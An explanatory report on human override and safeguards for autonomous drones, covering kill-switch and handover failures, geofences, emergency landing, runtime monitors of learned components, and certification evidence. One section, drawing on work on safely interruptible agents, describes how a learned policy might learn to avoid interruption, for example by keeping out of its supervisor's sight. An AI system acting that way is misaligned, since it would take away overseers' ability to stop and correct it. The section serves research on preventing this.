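Taking control can itself cause an accident, because the drone's behaviour changes at the handover. In PX4's autonomous "offboard" mode, onboard software flies the drone and the pilot's throttle stick has no effect. In "stabilized" mode, the autopilot keeps the drone level but the stick sets the thrust. If the stick is slightly above the middle when the pilot switches from offboard to stabilized mode, the drone climbs.

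During a test flight by Chambers and colleagues in spring 2023, one corner of the drone's planned route crossed its geofence, and the pilot had not set a response for a breach. At the fence the drone switched to stabilized mode, with the throttle just above neutral. It climbed rapidly and flew north, reaching 734 feet (224 metres) above the ground, nearly twice the legal limit of 400 feet. The pilot, who had only been supervising until then, lost track of where the drone was going and didn't act in time. The team considered it short-sighted to blame the operator for such accidents and looked for weaknesses in the design.

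They used fuzz testing, trying many varied inputs to provoke failures. They varied the flight mode, throttle position, wind, fence settings and the moment a person acted. This gave about 160,000 combinations, of which they ran 700 with a simulated pilot. They then chose 29 for two researchers to repeat with a real hand-held controller and a simulated drone.

The team judged 19 of the 29 outcomes problematic, but it deliberately included tests with abnormal results, so this share is not a general failure rate for overrides. The pilot used the kill switch in three tests. One drone landed immediately, as intended, and another flew back to its launch point. In the third test, the onboard software kept issuing commands that conflicted with the pilot's, and the drone crashed.

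In another simulated test, the pilot switched to stabilized mode while the drone was climbing. The drone continued to a height of 377 metres and a distance of more than 550 metres before the tester ordered it to land. The tests also showed that a switch on the controller let the pilot select offboard mode by hand, after which the drone did not respond to the controller. In other cases the drone changed mode without alerting the pilot.

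Five of the 29 tests involved control sticks in the wrong position, and the team traced the throttle errors to the take-off procedure. PX4 required the throttle to be fully down before the motors could start, but a pilot ready to take over needed it in the middle. Pilots had to move it during take-off, often while supervising several drones. They almost always remembered to, but often left it slightly off-center. A reminder wouldn't have fixed this, so the team changed the software to allow take-off with the throttle in the middle. They also designed an alert for a stick in the wrong position. These changes removed a task from the pilot and made the override more reliable.

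### The kill switch at Goodwood

A kill switch is the override of last resort, so it should work when everything else has failed. On 4 July 2019, the kill switch on a 95 kg Alauda Airspeeder Mk II failed in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The aircraft was a radio-controlled prototype for a crewed racing craft. It had no learned components, and its flight controller could do little more than keep it level.

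About 65 seconds after take-off, the aircraft levelled off without a command, and the pilot realised that the controls no longer worked. The pilot immediately told a colleague to use the kill switch, which had no effect. The aircraft had been climbing in a turn, and the flight controller kept the last throttle setting, as its designers intended, so the aircraft kept climbing for more than four minutes. It reached about 8,000 feet (2,400 metres), in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When the battery ran down, the aircraft fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, without hurting anyone.

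The switch was nominally independent, with its own battery and radio frequency. But the person using it had to type a command into a laptop, and the transmitter was a bare circuit board hanging from the laptop by its cable. The link worked in only one direction, so nobody could tell that it had failed until they needed it. The crew had operated the switch successfully on the ground before the flight, but they had never tested its range. They had tested the range of the flight-control link, but only by carrying the control box around the site outside the aircraft's aluminium frame. According to the company's safety documents, every spotter would have a kill switch, but there was only one on the day.

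After the crash, investigators found that a relay and a power lead had come off the switch's circuit board, which the impact may have caused. After they reattached both, the switch worked every time. The aircraft carried no flight recorder, and the AAIB could not establish exactly why control was lost. The aircraft was so poorly built that the accident is little evidence of how often kill switches fail on commercial drones, but those switches all involve the same design choices as this one.

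The company wired the switch so that the motors would keep running if the switch lost power, because a fault in it would otherwise bring down a working aircraft. The opposite design cuts the motors unless a steady "all is well" signal arrives. It would probably have ended this flight much earlier, but over a town it could turn a brief radio dropout into a fatal accident. A two-way link partly avoids this dilemma, because the crew can see that the switch has stopped responding while they can still land normally.

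The company left the decision to a person, and its procedure gave the crew time to move people away and try to regain control before they cut the power. The investigators considered automatic activation safer in this case. Waiting also made cutting the power more dangerous, because the aircraft at first climbed about 10 metres per second. Even from the display height of 20 metres, an aircraft flying at 25 m/s would travel 50 metres after the motors stopped. The pilot reached that speed, although the permitted maximum was 11 m/s, which would have reduced the distance to about 22 metres.

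### Attention, trust and a dozen drones

A working override switch is no use if nobody realises in time that they need it, and reliable automation makes the need harder to notice. If one flight in 1,000 needs help, a coordinator who oversees 100 flights a day handles a real problem once every ten days on average. People in that position tend to trust the automation more and check it less. The British drone lost in a gorge, whose pilot relied too much on obstacle avoidance, shows that this can lead to an accident, though a single case can't show how common it is.

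How the software involves the person seems to matter. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) put 27 people, most with no flying experience, in a simulator of an autonomous crewed aircraft and asked them to identify ships while staying away from armed ones. In one version the software suggested better search patterns, and the person accepted or rejected them. In another, a safety filter based on control barrier functions blended the person's chosen route with its own avoidance manoeuvres.

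When the workload was high, participants had the best awareness of the situation in the version that required them to review suggestions. A different version, which filtered their commands for safety, reduced damage to the aircraft and got high ratings, but missions took longer. Participants were frustrated when the software changed their route without explaining why. A drone could use both methods, with a filter for the last few seconds and human review for slower decisions. However, the participants were on board one simulated aircraft and busy with a mission, which is quite different from watching a dozen deliveries.

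That would probably be hard. A coordinator who looks at each of 12 drones in turn for 5 seconds returns to each one every minute. If a problem starts at a random moment, 30 seconds pass on average before the coordinator looks at that drone. At 20 m/s, the drone flies 600 metres in that time.

Alarms remove most of that wait but create a queue. Suppose each drone raises an alarm every 30 minutes on average and the coordinator needs one minute to deal with it. While the coordinator handles one alarm, the chance that at least one of the other 11 drones raises another is

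$$1 - e^{-11/30} \approx 0.31$$

This assumes that the alarms are unrelated. Fog or a radio outage can affect all 12 drones at once, and the coordinator is least able to help when so many need it. The coordinator also depends on the monitors to raise alarms. If the network misses a wire and no monitor detects the error, the screen shows a normal flight.

### Deciding what to ask a person

One response is to involve people only in decisions where they can add something. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a design, CAIRN, for groups of drones that search for missing people. A language model interprets clues, such as a hat floating in a lake, and suggests how to change the search. Rules then determine whether the drones may act on the suggestion or need a person's approval.

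The main rule depends on how sure the system is about its search strategy. It assigns each strategy a probability $p_i$ and measures the overall uncertainty by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is zero when one strategy is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The paper gives two examples with five strategies.

| | Search the region | Waterways | Trails | Shelters | Contours | Entropy |
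|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite | 65% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 5% | 1.6 |
| No favourite | 23% | 22% | 22% | 21% | 12% | 2.3 |

When one strategy ranks clearly above the rest, a drone may follow it or switch to it, but needs approval to switch to any other. When none does, the drone may switch freely among the strategies close to the top, as long as it notifies the operator. The drones get more freedom when the system is less certain because, if four strategies look about equally good, choosing the wrong one makes little difference on average, and asking a person each time would take up their attention for little benefit.

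A single strong clue usually can't displace a strategy that is clearly the most probable. The system multiplies the probability of the strategy the clue supports by up to 1.8, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. In the first example, a red hat in the lake would raise the waterways strategy from 12% to about 20%, with the regional search still ahead at 59%. A person would therefore have to approve the switch. This limits the damage if the language model has misinterpreted the clue. In a similar case, seven drones searched for a lost girl in a simulation. The operator confirmed the change of strategy, and a drone found her by the lake.

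Other rules block detours whose likely benefit doesn't justify them, and refer legal or ethical conflicts to the operator. All the rules operate within a fixed safety envelope that no decision by the language model may break: a minimum altitude, a maximum range, geofences and a battery reserve.

The language model's five reasoning steps took 30 to 45 seconds each, or about two and a half to four minutes in total. Waiting for a person's approval adds little to that, and a search can usually tolerate the delay. The envelope handles anything that needs a faster response. But Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested the design only in a simulation that left out take-off and collision avoidance, and they chose many of its settings by judgement. They did not test whether operators approve the right requests, or whether operators still read the requests after dozens of them.

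### When a person and a safeguard disagree

CAIRN's envelope overrides the language model, but it is less obvious what should happen when a person orders the drone to cross a fence or steers against a safety filter.

The case for the safeguard rests on speed and the kinds of mistakes people make. A geofence can respond within a fraction of a second, while a person who has misunderstood the situation may need ten seconds to notice the error. The pilot who flew over a baseball stadium had seen a warning and ignored it. After the F-16 pilot passed out, the instructor's calls could not save the pilot, but Auto GCAS did. An attacker who gains access to the radio link could also more easily defeat a safeguard that any command can switch off.

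A person may need to override a safeguard because it is acting on wrong data. Chambers and colleagues compare the tug-of-war in their tests to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In both, software on a Boeing 737 MAX wrongly calculated that the nose was too high and repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots tried to pull it up. A smaller example is the drone in Georgia whose own geofence kept it from landing or reaching its home point. A person may also have a good reason to override a correct limit, for example to cross a geofence to get out of a helicopter's way.

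It would help to know whether the person or the geofence is usually right when they disagree. Suppose the fence wrongly blocks one flight in 1,000, and people wrongly try to cross it in ten flights in 1,000. Then the person is right in only one of 11 disagreements. If the official map is bad and the pilots are careful, the numbers could easily be reversed. The consequences of each mistake also matter, since wrongly blocking a delivery wastes a trip, while wrongly blocking an escape manoeuvre could kill someone.

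Whether a person can overrule the drone's safeguards should depend on the command and the limit involved. A person should always be able to make the flight more cautious, for example by ordering the drone to hold or land, unless that would break a more important limit. Relaxing a limit should require a deliberate step that applies to one geofence, lasts a short time and is recorded. Somebody could take that step before take-off for a rescue team that has permission to enter closed airspace. Nobody has time to make a considered decision to relax a limit that protects against an immediate collision, so the safety filter should normally overrule the person there, provided that the person can switch it off entirely once its data is clearly wrong.

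Whatever the order of priority, the drone must follow one source of commands at a time and show the person which one. The worst result in Chambers and colleagues' kill-switch tests came from neither source overriding the other.

### Whether a policy can learn to avoid interruption

Human override could also fail because of how a policy was trained. Suppose a drone learns by trial and error to make deliveries, and a supervisor sometimes stops it during training. If it earns less reward when it is stopped, it may learn to avoid whatever usually comes before an interruption. That is fine if it learns to stay away from people, but it is a problem if the drone learns to stay where the supervisor can't see it.

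*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) shows that whether interruptions change what a drone learns to prefer depends on the learning method. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for completing route A, but the supervisor stops half of the attempts, which then earn nothing. Route B earns 7 points and nobody interrupts it. Sarsa learns from what happened, so it values route A at about 5 and comes to prefer B. Q-learning values each situation by the best action available there, even if the supervisor forced a different one. It still values route A at 10, so the interruptions don't change its preference. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, including that the agent keeps exploring, and that Sarsa has it too after a small change.

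This risk is modest for most drones today. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn from interruptions unless the operator later retrains it on recorded flights. PX4's experimental control network receives only position error, orientation and velocities, so its inputs don't directly show that a person is about to intervene. The risk is greater for a policy that plans whole routes and trains on its own flight records. Developers can reduce it by marking interruptions in those records as the supervisor's actions. Similarly, Hamilton and colleagues found that it mattered whether the training software recorded a filter's command as the policy's own.

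### Who has to be able to intervene

The law also affects how much a person can do. Under Part 107, the current US rules for most small commercial drones, a certificated remote pilot is directly responsible for the flight. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight, and nobody may fly more than one drone at a time without a waiver.

The proposed Part 108 would move responsibility to the company. The trade news site DroneLife (2025) notes that Part 107 made waivers for whole companies difficult because each had to be in one person's name. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the flight coordinator would "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". Neither the coordinator nor the operations supervisor would need a pilot's certificate.

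The European Union sorts drone flights into three risk categories, which AAIB summarises as "open" for low-risk flights with drones under 25 kg, "specific" for riskier flights that need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and "certified" for flights as risky as crewed flight. Under EU law, an operation is "autonomous" only if the remote pilot can't intervene. A drone following a programmed route counts as "automatic" if a pilot can take over.

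| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The remote pilot | Mainly the company | The operator and the remote pilot |
| Qualification | FAA certificate | Training by the company | Usually training and a test in the open category; otherwise depends on the risk |
| Keeping the drone in sight | Required without a waiver | Not required | Generally required in the open category |
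| Intervention | The pilot must be able to direct the drone | The coordinator intervenes if necessary | The pilot must be able to keep control in the open category; otherwise depends on the authorisation |

How many drones one person may watch remains the most important open question. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists a limit of 100 active drones for a delivery company with a permit, the simpler of two approvals. This limit applies to the company's whole fleet, not to the number one person may watch. The permit also covers only delivery drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg), so Amazon would need the more demanding operating certificate for the MK30. The FAA says it would evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case.

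None of this is law yet. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final rule went to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July 2026 and was still with them on 8 December, a day after Congress's deadline. The final rule may differ from the proposal.

### Support for human control, or a replacement

DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that many drone operators object to the proposal's limits on manual control. Coordinators would give high-level commands through a simplified interface, which effectively rules out flying the drone by hand. The operators argued that this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. An alternative published by DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 but add a path for low-risk flights with a certificated pilot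 in charge, who flies by hand or supervises a simple programmed route.

The operators are right about some flights. A pilot inspecting a bridge from nearby can see a cable the drone's network has missed, and the August 2023 rescue shows what such a pilot can do. Banning manual control on such flights would remove a safeguard that doesn't depend on the drone's sensors.

The argument is much weaker for a delivery drone several kilometres away. Its pilot would rely on delayed video and the drone's own position data, with perhaps a dozen other flights to watch. The handover failures reported by Chambers and colleagues suggest that "hold", "return" and "land" commands are probably safer than control sticks at that distance. Automating the rest of the flying takes away little real control, because the pilot would not have time to use it.

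People can still control such flights through slower decisions, such as where to place the geofences, which safeguard has priority, how many drones fly at once and whether to ground the fleet when fog is forecast. These decisions can prevent more accidents than a last-second takeover, but only if the person making them can stop flights without needing the sales department to agree. An additional duty to intervene is meaningful only if coordinators can fulfil it. Before approving a staffing level, the FAA could test this by having operators insert simulated faults into normal shifts without warning and measure how long the coordinators take to respond. If they typically take 30 seconds, the safety case shouldn't rely on a person for anything that happens faster.

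## Lost link, emergency landing and flight termination

A coordinator can order a drone to hold, return or land only while the radio link works. If the link fails, the drone has to follow instructions written before take-off. It also needs such instructions for failures that develop too quickly for a person to respond, even when the link works.

### From waiting to cutting the power

The software treats the link as lost when regular signals stop arriving. Many dropouts are short, so a sensible first response is to wait, preferably in a hover, for as long as the battery allows. If the drone has $t_b$ seconds of flight left, is a distance $D$ from home and flies at speed $v$ against a headwind $w$, it can wait at most

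$$t_{\text{wait}} = t_b - \frac{D}{v - w} - t_r$$

where $t_r$ is a reserve for landing. With 10 minutes of battery, 5 km to fly at 20 m/s and a one-minute reserve, the drone can wait almost five minutes in calm air. A headwind of 8 m/s reduces that to two minutes.

The later steps generally need less working equipment but accept more harm.

| Step | What must still work | Harm it accepts |
|---|---|---|
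| Wait | Position estimate, motors, battery | Less battery for every later step |
| Return by a planned route | Position estimate, and battery for the whole route | A longer flight with a fault that nobody can assess |
| Divert to a prepared site | Position estimate, and battery for a shorter route | A drone on the ground with no staff nearby |
| Land now | Control of height and tilt | Damage or injury to whatever is below |
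| Cut power | A shut-off that works even if the autopilot has failed | An unbraked fall and the loss of the drone |
| Open a parachute after cutting power | Enough height, and a canopy that opens | A landing wherever the wind carries the drone |

The simplest way for a drone to return home is in a straight line, but that path may run into a tower or cross a closed area. A planned route avoids obstacles known when it was planned, and air traffic controllers can learn it in advance. *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (Loera Ponce et al., 2024) states that most available drones can only return home after a malfunction.

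### What a parachute can and can't do

A parachute needs height because the drone falls freely until the canopy fills. Suppose the system takes one second to detect the failure and fire the parachute, and the canopy takes another second to open. A hovering drone would fall about 20 metres in those two seconds and reach 20 m/s. If it needs another 15 metres to slow down, the minimum height is about 35 metres. A drone like Amazon's MK30 cruises above that height, but a parachute would not protect it during the last part of its descent to a customer's garden.

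Once the canopy is open, the drone settles at the speed where air resistance equals its weight:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2mg}{\rho\, C_D A}}$$

Here $m$ is the drone's mass, $g$ is gravity, $\rho$ is the density of air, $A$ is the canopy's area and $C_D$ is its drag coefficient, which depends on its shape. With a typical $C_D$ of 1.5, a 35 kg drone needs a canopy of about 15 square metres to descend at 5 m/s. It then lands with about 440 joules of kinetic energy, compared with nearly 19,000 after an unbraked fall from 55 metres. This is still about three times the 140 joules that the AAIB said could kill someone.

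A canopy of 47 square metres would reduce the impact energy to 140 joules in still air. The drone would also descend more slowly, so from a height of 55 metres in an 8 m/s wind it would drift about 155 metres, instead of 88 metres with the smaller canopy. Wind also adds to the impact energy, so a 35 kg drone that drifts at 8 m/s while descending at 5 m/s hits with almost 1,600 joules. A parachute therefore makes a heavy drone much less dangerous, but it is still not safe for the drone to land on people.

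### NASA's flights through a series of hazards

Someone has to decide beforehand how the drone should respond to each kind of emergency. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes NASA flights that tested one set of rules for this. The team put separate computers on an eight-rotor drone with a commercial autopilot. Software on these computers monitored the flight for hazards and sent the autopilot a command when it detected one.

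| Hazard | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Too few satellites or too large a position error (failure levels: 6 satellites, 10 metres) | Land immediately |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Lost pilot link | Control signal below its minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Nearby obstacle | A mapped building or tree within 15 metres | Hover |
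| Possible loss of control | Depends on its likelihood and the people below | Continue, fly to the assigned point or land immediately |

When several hazards occurred together, an immediate landing took priority over an assigned landing, and both took priority over a hover. Another program checked that the autopilot could carry out the command. It allowed an immediate landing in any state, a hover only if navigation was healthy, and an assigned landing only if navigation was healthy and the coordinates were valid.

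For the last hazard, the software estimated the risk to people on the ground. Once a second, it used the drone's position, height, speed and heading and the wind to predict where the drone would hit the ground if it lost control. It then estimated the probability of a casualty from the population density there, how many people were sheltered indoors, the area the drone would strike and its energy at impact. A simplified version of this calculation, for small probabilities, is

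$$P_c \approx n\,A\,(1-s)\,q$$

where $n$ is the number of people per square metre, $A$ is the area struck, $s$ is the share of people under shelter and $q$ is the chance that a hit causes an injury. Take an area of 5 square metres and assume that every hit injures. In a district with 5,000 people per square kilometre, 80% of them indoors, the probability is 0.5%. Over an outdoor crowd with one person per 10 square metres, it is about 50%.

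The software sorted this probability into four levels of severity and combined it with four levels of likelihood that the drone would lose control. To avoid damaging the drone, the team simulated a constant high wind, which put that likelihood at 10% or more. The response then depended only on how many people were below.

The team first made 61 flights in which the software only recorded its commands, then 54 in which it could control the drone. The buildings and crowds were virtual. On one flight, the drone hovered twice near buildings, turned towards its landing point when it approached a dense crowd, and later began an immediate landing over people. On another, the software responded six times, to buildings, crowds and finally a low battery.

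During that second flight, the signal between the drone and the ground station also weakened unexpectedly, and the autopilot's own emergency rule sent the drone towards a landing site. After a few seconds, the pilot used a separate control link to order a hover, then waited about a minute for the signal to recover. The flight then continued. A rule that made the drone wait first would have avoided the diversion, but one dropout is weak evidence for how long the wait should usually be.

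In these flights, the software chose the intended response to each hazard in turn, but the pilot took back control after each one, so the flights don't show that the responses work from start to finish. The commands also relied on the commercial autopilot, and Ancel and colleagues note that a full system would need an independent controller in case the autopilot could no longer fly the drone.

The rule to land immediately when over people is the most questionable. A controlled descent is gentler than a fall and ends the risk sooner, but in a real city it could bring the drone down into the crowd. Flying 30 metres to an empty lawn might be much safer if the drone could find one.

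### Letting a learned model choose the landing site

A stored map can show the lawn but not the people who are on it today, so the drone needs to look. Recognising people, cars and grass from above calls for a trained network, which makes the learned component part of the safety function. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts point out in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that the safest site is not always the closest, and that the drone may already have a fault when it has to fly there.

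Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, built an emergency landing system and measured how well monitors caught its mistakes. A network labels each pixel of a camera image taken from about 50 metres up as one of eight categories, such as road, building, tree or person. Conventional code discards every spot with a road, car or building within a safety radius. It then groups the remaining spots into a short list, ranked by what they contain and how far they are from roads, cars and buildings.

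A monitor checks the highest-ranked site first. The network first runs on a shrunken image because the full one would take about a minute. The monitor then runs the same network at full resolution on the area around the site. It also checks for uncertainty. If the network scores both "tree" and "road" above 0.25 for any pixel, the monitor treats that pixel as possibly unsafe and rejects the site. The drone goes to the first site that passes. If none does, it cuts its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

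The team tested this on 70 city images, first unaltered and then with simulated faults and bad conditions. A site counted as unsafe if it contained any road, car or building. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Images | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Share of accepted sites that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.6% | 18.7% | 7% |
| Changed brightness | 93.0% | 25.1% | 10% |
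| Fog | 78.3% | 30.2% | 25% |
| Motion blur | 96.6% | 53.7% | 5% |

Fog is the worst case because the network proposes more unsafe sites and the monitor misses more of them. The shares cover all accepted sites, but the drone would pick the highest-ranked one, so its actual choice could be safer. With motion blur, the monitor lets few unsafe sites through but rejects more than half of the safe ones, which makes the drone more likely to use its parachute.

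Guerin and colleagues also measured the whole system's benefit on a hazard scale from 0 to 1. On unaltered images, using the network to choose a site lowered the average hazard by 0.50 compared with opening the parachute on the spot. The full-resolution check lowered it by another 0.14. Adding the uncertainty check raised the share of unsafe sites caught from 81.6% to 89.6%, but reduced the monitor's benefit from 0.14 to 0.12 because the monitor rejected more safe sites. A third method, which ran the network ten times with parts of it randomly switched off, took about half a minute per image and hardly helped. They concluded that such monitors were not yet robust enough for critical systems, although even an imperfect site choice was better than opening a parachute at random.

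*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which Guerin co-wrote, proposes reporting how many dangerous cases each monitor catches, how many it misses and how many safe cases it wrongly rejects. Reporting all three would make it harder to advertise a high detection rate for a monitor that rejects nearly everything.

Even with a perfect network, someone has to decide which ground is safe, and researchers disagree. Guerin and colleagues rule out all roads but rank people as less hazardous than trees, because they assume a parachute landing. By the calculation above, that would be a bad assumption for a 35 kg drone. *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (De la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) gives people and vehicles the highest risk score, 4, and grass 0. *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe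 Landing Zone Detection* (2026) treats walkways as suitable ground. It can also accept an empty road, but discards the whole connected stretch if a vehicle's safety buffer touches it.

Moving hazards are a further difficulty, since a gap in traffic can look like a good landing site. De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues therefore keep a map of the highest risk the drone has seen at each point since the emergency began:

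$$R_k(x,y) = \max\big(R_{k-1}(x,y),\; r_k(x,y)\big)$$

where $r_k$ is the risk in the latest image. If a car crosses a patch of road, that patch stays dangerous on the map after the car has gone. A person whom the network detects in one frame and misses in the next also stays on the map. The drawback is that a false detection stays too, so the drone can gradually run out of acceptable sites. The method also needs to know how the camera has moved to line up the images, which may be difficult if the emergency is a navigation failure.

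The system landed successfully in over 90% of tests. The tests used an emulated drone and recorded footage of real streets, so the people and traffic were realistic but the drone's faults, wind and landing were not. A failure rate of up to 10% may be acceptable if the alternative is a blind descent into traffic, but it would be far too high for routine landings.

Some researchers now use language models to judge what is near the landing site. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026), a small model on the drone sets safety margins for a conventional planner. When the model received relevant information from a database and had to answer in a strict format, the drone landed successfully in 74% to 96% of trials, depending on the surroundings. Without the retrieved information, the success rate fell to between 6% and 12%, compared with 28% to 34% for the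 planner alone, because the model's invented or badly formed answers disrupted the planner. Adding a learned component for safety can therefore make landings less reliable, which is a good reason for the planner to ignore any answer that fails a simple check.

### When hundreds of drones came down over water

Fixed rules avoid that problem, but they fail when the conditions they assume don't hold. On 14 July 2023, 427 of the 500 drones in a Melbourne light show ended up in Victoria Harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated the accident in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*. The drones weighed 725 grams each, followed timed waypoints and had no sensors for avoiding one another. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 m/s. The crew had measured the wind only at ground level, where the last reading was 7 m/s.

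Shortly after launch, the drones flew into winds above the limit, and as they moved out over the water the wind reached 18.5 m/s. The pilot's screen showed the wind speed, but the pilot didn't know about that display, and it gave no alarm. Drones drifted out of position and collided. The pilot ordered the whole swarm to hold position.

Data in the ATSB's report suggest that the hold command was more responsible than the automatic emergency modes for most of the drones descending into the water, although the report's summary attributes the descents to the emergency modes. Most drones were still in hold mode when the ground station lost contact with them. The manufacturer found that their motors could no longer provide enough lift as they struggled against the wind, and they sank slowly into the harbour.

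Holding position is normally the mildest emergency response, but it works only if the drone can do so. The alternatives were also poor, because ordering all the drones home would probably have caused more collisions, and the geofence rule cut the motors of any drone that strayed outside and failed to return. The best chance to prevent the accident had come earlier. The ATSB concluded that a single test drone sent up to show height would very likely have met the same wind.

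The operator preferred to fly over water because it keeps the public away, and the crew's briefing listed a water landing as the last resort for a drone with certain faults. The main harm was therefore to the drones, and divers never recovered 191 of them. But the safety margin for people was small. The exclusion zone extended only about 47 to 54 metres from the edge of the show's geofence to a public jetty. The operator's own rules required at least 70 metres, and the ATSB calculated that more than 100 metres was needed in the actual wind. Ignoring air resistance, a 725-gram drone reaches 140 joules after falling about 20 metres, and the show's planned maximum height was 126 metres.

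A drone show in Sydney on 25 May 2026 illustrates an automatic landing rule more clearly. The ATSB recorded 89 drones lost in collisions with water and the ground. According to Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*, the operator, SkyMagic, blamed an unexpected change in radio frequency that made the drones' positions less accurate and triggered emergency landings. SkyMagic said no drone left the safety boundary. A witness quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* said one fell within metres of people. The ATSB expected to finish its investigation by the end of 2026.

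NASA's test software had the same rule to land immediately when satellite navigation fails. The rule makes some sense, because a drone that can't determine its position can't reliably fly to a distant landing site. But it doesn't need satellites to move a few metres away from a person it has detected. A downward camera and a landing-site network could help it do this, provided that the drone can measure its movement relative to the ground and still has enough control to steer.

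## Evidence that a learned component is reliable enough to fly

Several of the safeguards described so far contain trained networks, including the one that picks an emergency landing site. Before a drone that relies on such a network flies over houses, somebody has to show that the network rarely fails. The obvious way is to fly the drone for a long time and count the network's failures.

### How many hours a test takes

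Suppose a component fails at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour. The chance that it gets through $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A failure-free test is good evidence against any rate that would have made such luck unlikely, say less than 5%. Setting $e^{-\lambda n}$ to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out:

$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

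Showing at 95% confidence that a component fails no more than once per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of flight without a failure. A single drone would have to fly day and night for 34 years. An Amazon site that flies about 200 hours a day would need just over four years, and ten such sites would need about five months. If the component fails once during the test, the total required rises to about 474,000 hours.

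One failure per 100,000 hours isn't a strict target, since each site would still have a failure about every 500 days. If the failure could kill someone, the company might aim for one in 10 million hours, which would take a single site more than 400 years to demonstrate.

The calculation also holds only if future flights resemble the test. If 300 of the 300,000 hours were in fog, the test shows only that the component fails less than once per 100 hours in fog. A company that then expands to a foggier city can't rely on the overall figure.

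Retraining also limits the flight evidence for each version. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, allows developers to train an updated version on data recorded in service, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. If a company with ten sites retrains its network every month, each version flies about 60,000 hours. Even a month without failures shows only that the version fails less than once per 20,000 hours.

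Starting again from zero is probably too strict, because a slightly retrained network usually behaves much like the old one. For a detector, the company can run the new version on images from earlier flights and have people review every image where the two versions disagree. This comparison saves a lot of flying, though it won't reveal a wire that both versions miss. It works less well for a policy that steers the drone, because the new policy would have flown a different path and recorded different images.

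### What simulation can add

Computers can accumulate hours much faster than drones. A thousand of them, each simulating flight at ten times normal speed, would get through 300,000 hours in 30. But this measures the failure rate in the simulator, and the real rate includes failures whose causes the simulator leaves out:

$$\lambda_{\text{real}} = \lambda_{\text{simulated causes}} + \lambda_{\text{omitted causes}}$$

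Suppose the simulations put the first term below one failure per million hours, and the drone has also flown 30,000 real hours without failing. The second term could still be as high as one per 10,000 hours. The real flights alone establish that limit, so millions of simulated hours hardly improve it. MonoRace ran into this problem with its simulated crash rates.

Simulation is more convincing when the uncertain part comes from real data. Amazon's study of collision avoidance reproduced the detection rates and position errors of the drone's software, and simulated the encounters, whose geometry is well understood. At ASTM's assumed maximum of one encounter every four days, meeting 10,000 aircraft in real operation would take about 110 years. The simulated collision rate is still only as accurate as the detection rates, which have to be measured in all the weather and light the drone will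 fly in.

Simulators are also good at finding failures that developers can fix. For example, a simulator can test a drone's response to a cable with the sun behind it hundreds of times in an afternoon. Finding fewer failures after each fix is encouraging, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary flights.

### Learning assurance, applied to a landing-pad detector

Testing can't settle whether a network is reliable enough to fly, so regulators also want evidence about how the developer made it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this "learning assurance". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes it as extending the usual process for aviation software to cover data and training. The developer has to show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough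 on inputs it has not processed before.

One example is a network that finds the landing pad at a delivery site. Its figures below are illustrative, but published studies of runway detectors address many of the same questions.

The first step is to decide how critical the detector is. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes three versions of a camera system that reads airport signs, whose levels depend on the system's role. A version that only informs the pilot can be level D, and a more automated one level C. If the output helps to steer an aircraft without a pilot, the system needs level B or A. The researchers have worked through the certification objectives for the first version and taken the second to level C.

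The landing-pad detector helps to steer, so on an airliner it would be near the top of that scale. The FAA is more lenient with small drones, and suggests that level D may be appropriate even for systems that could cause a loss of control. Under US rules, a small drone weighs less than 55 pounds (25 kg), so Amazon's 35 kg MK30 would not qualify.

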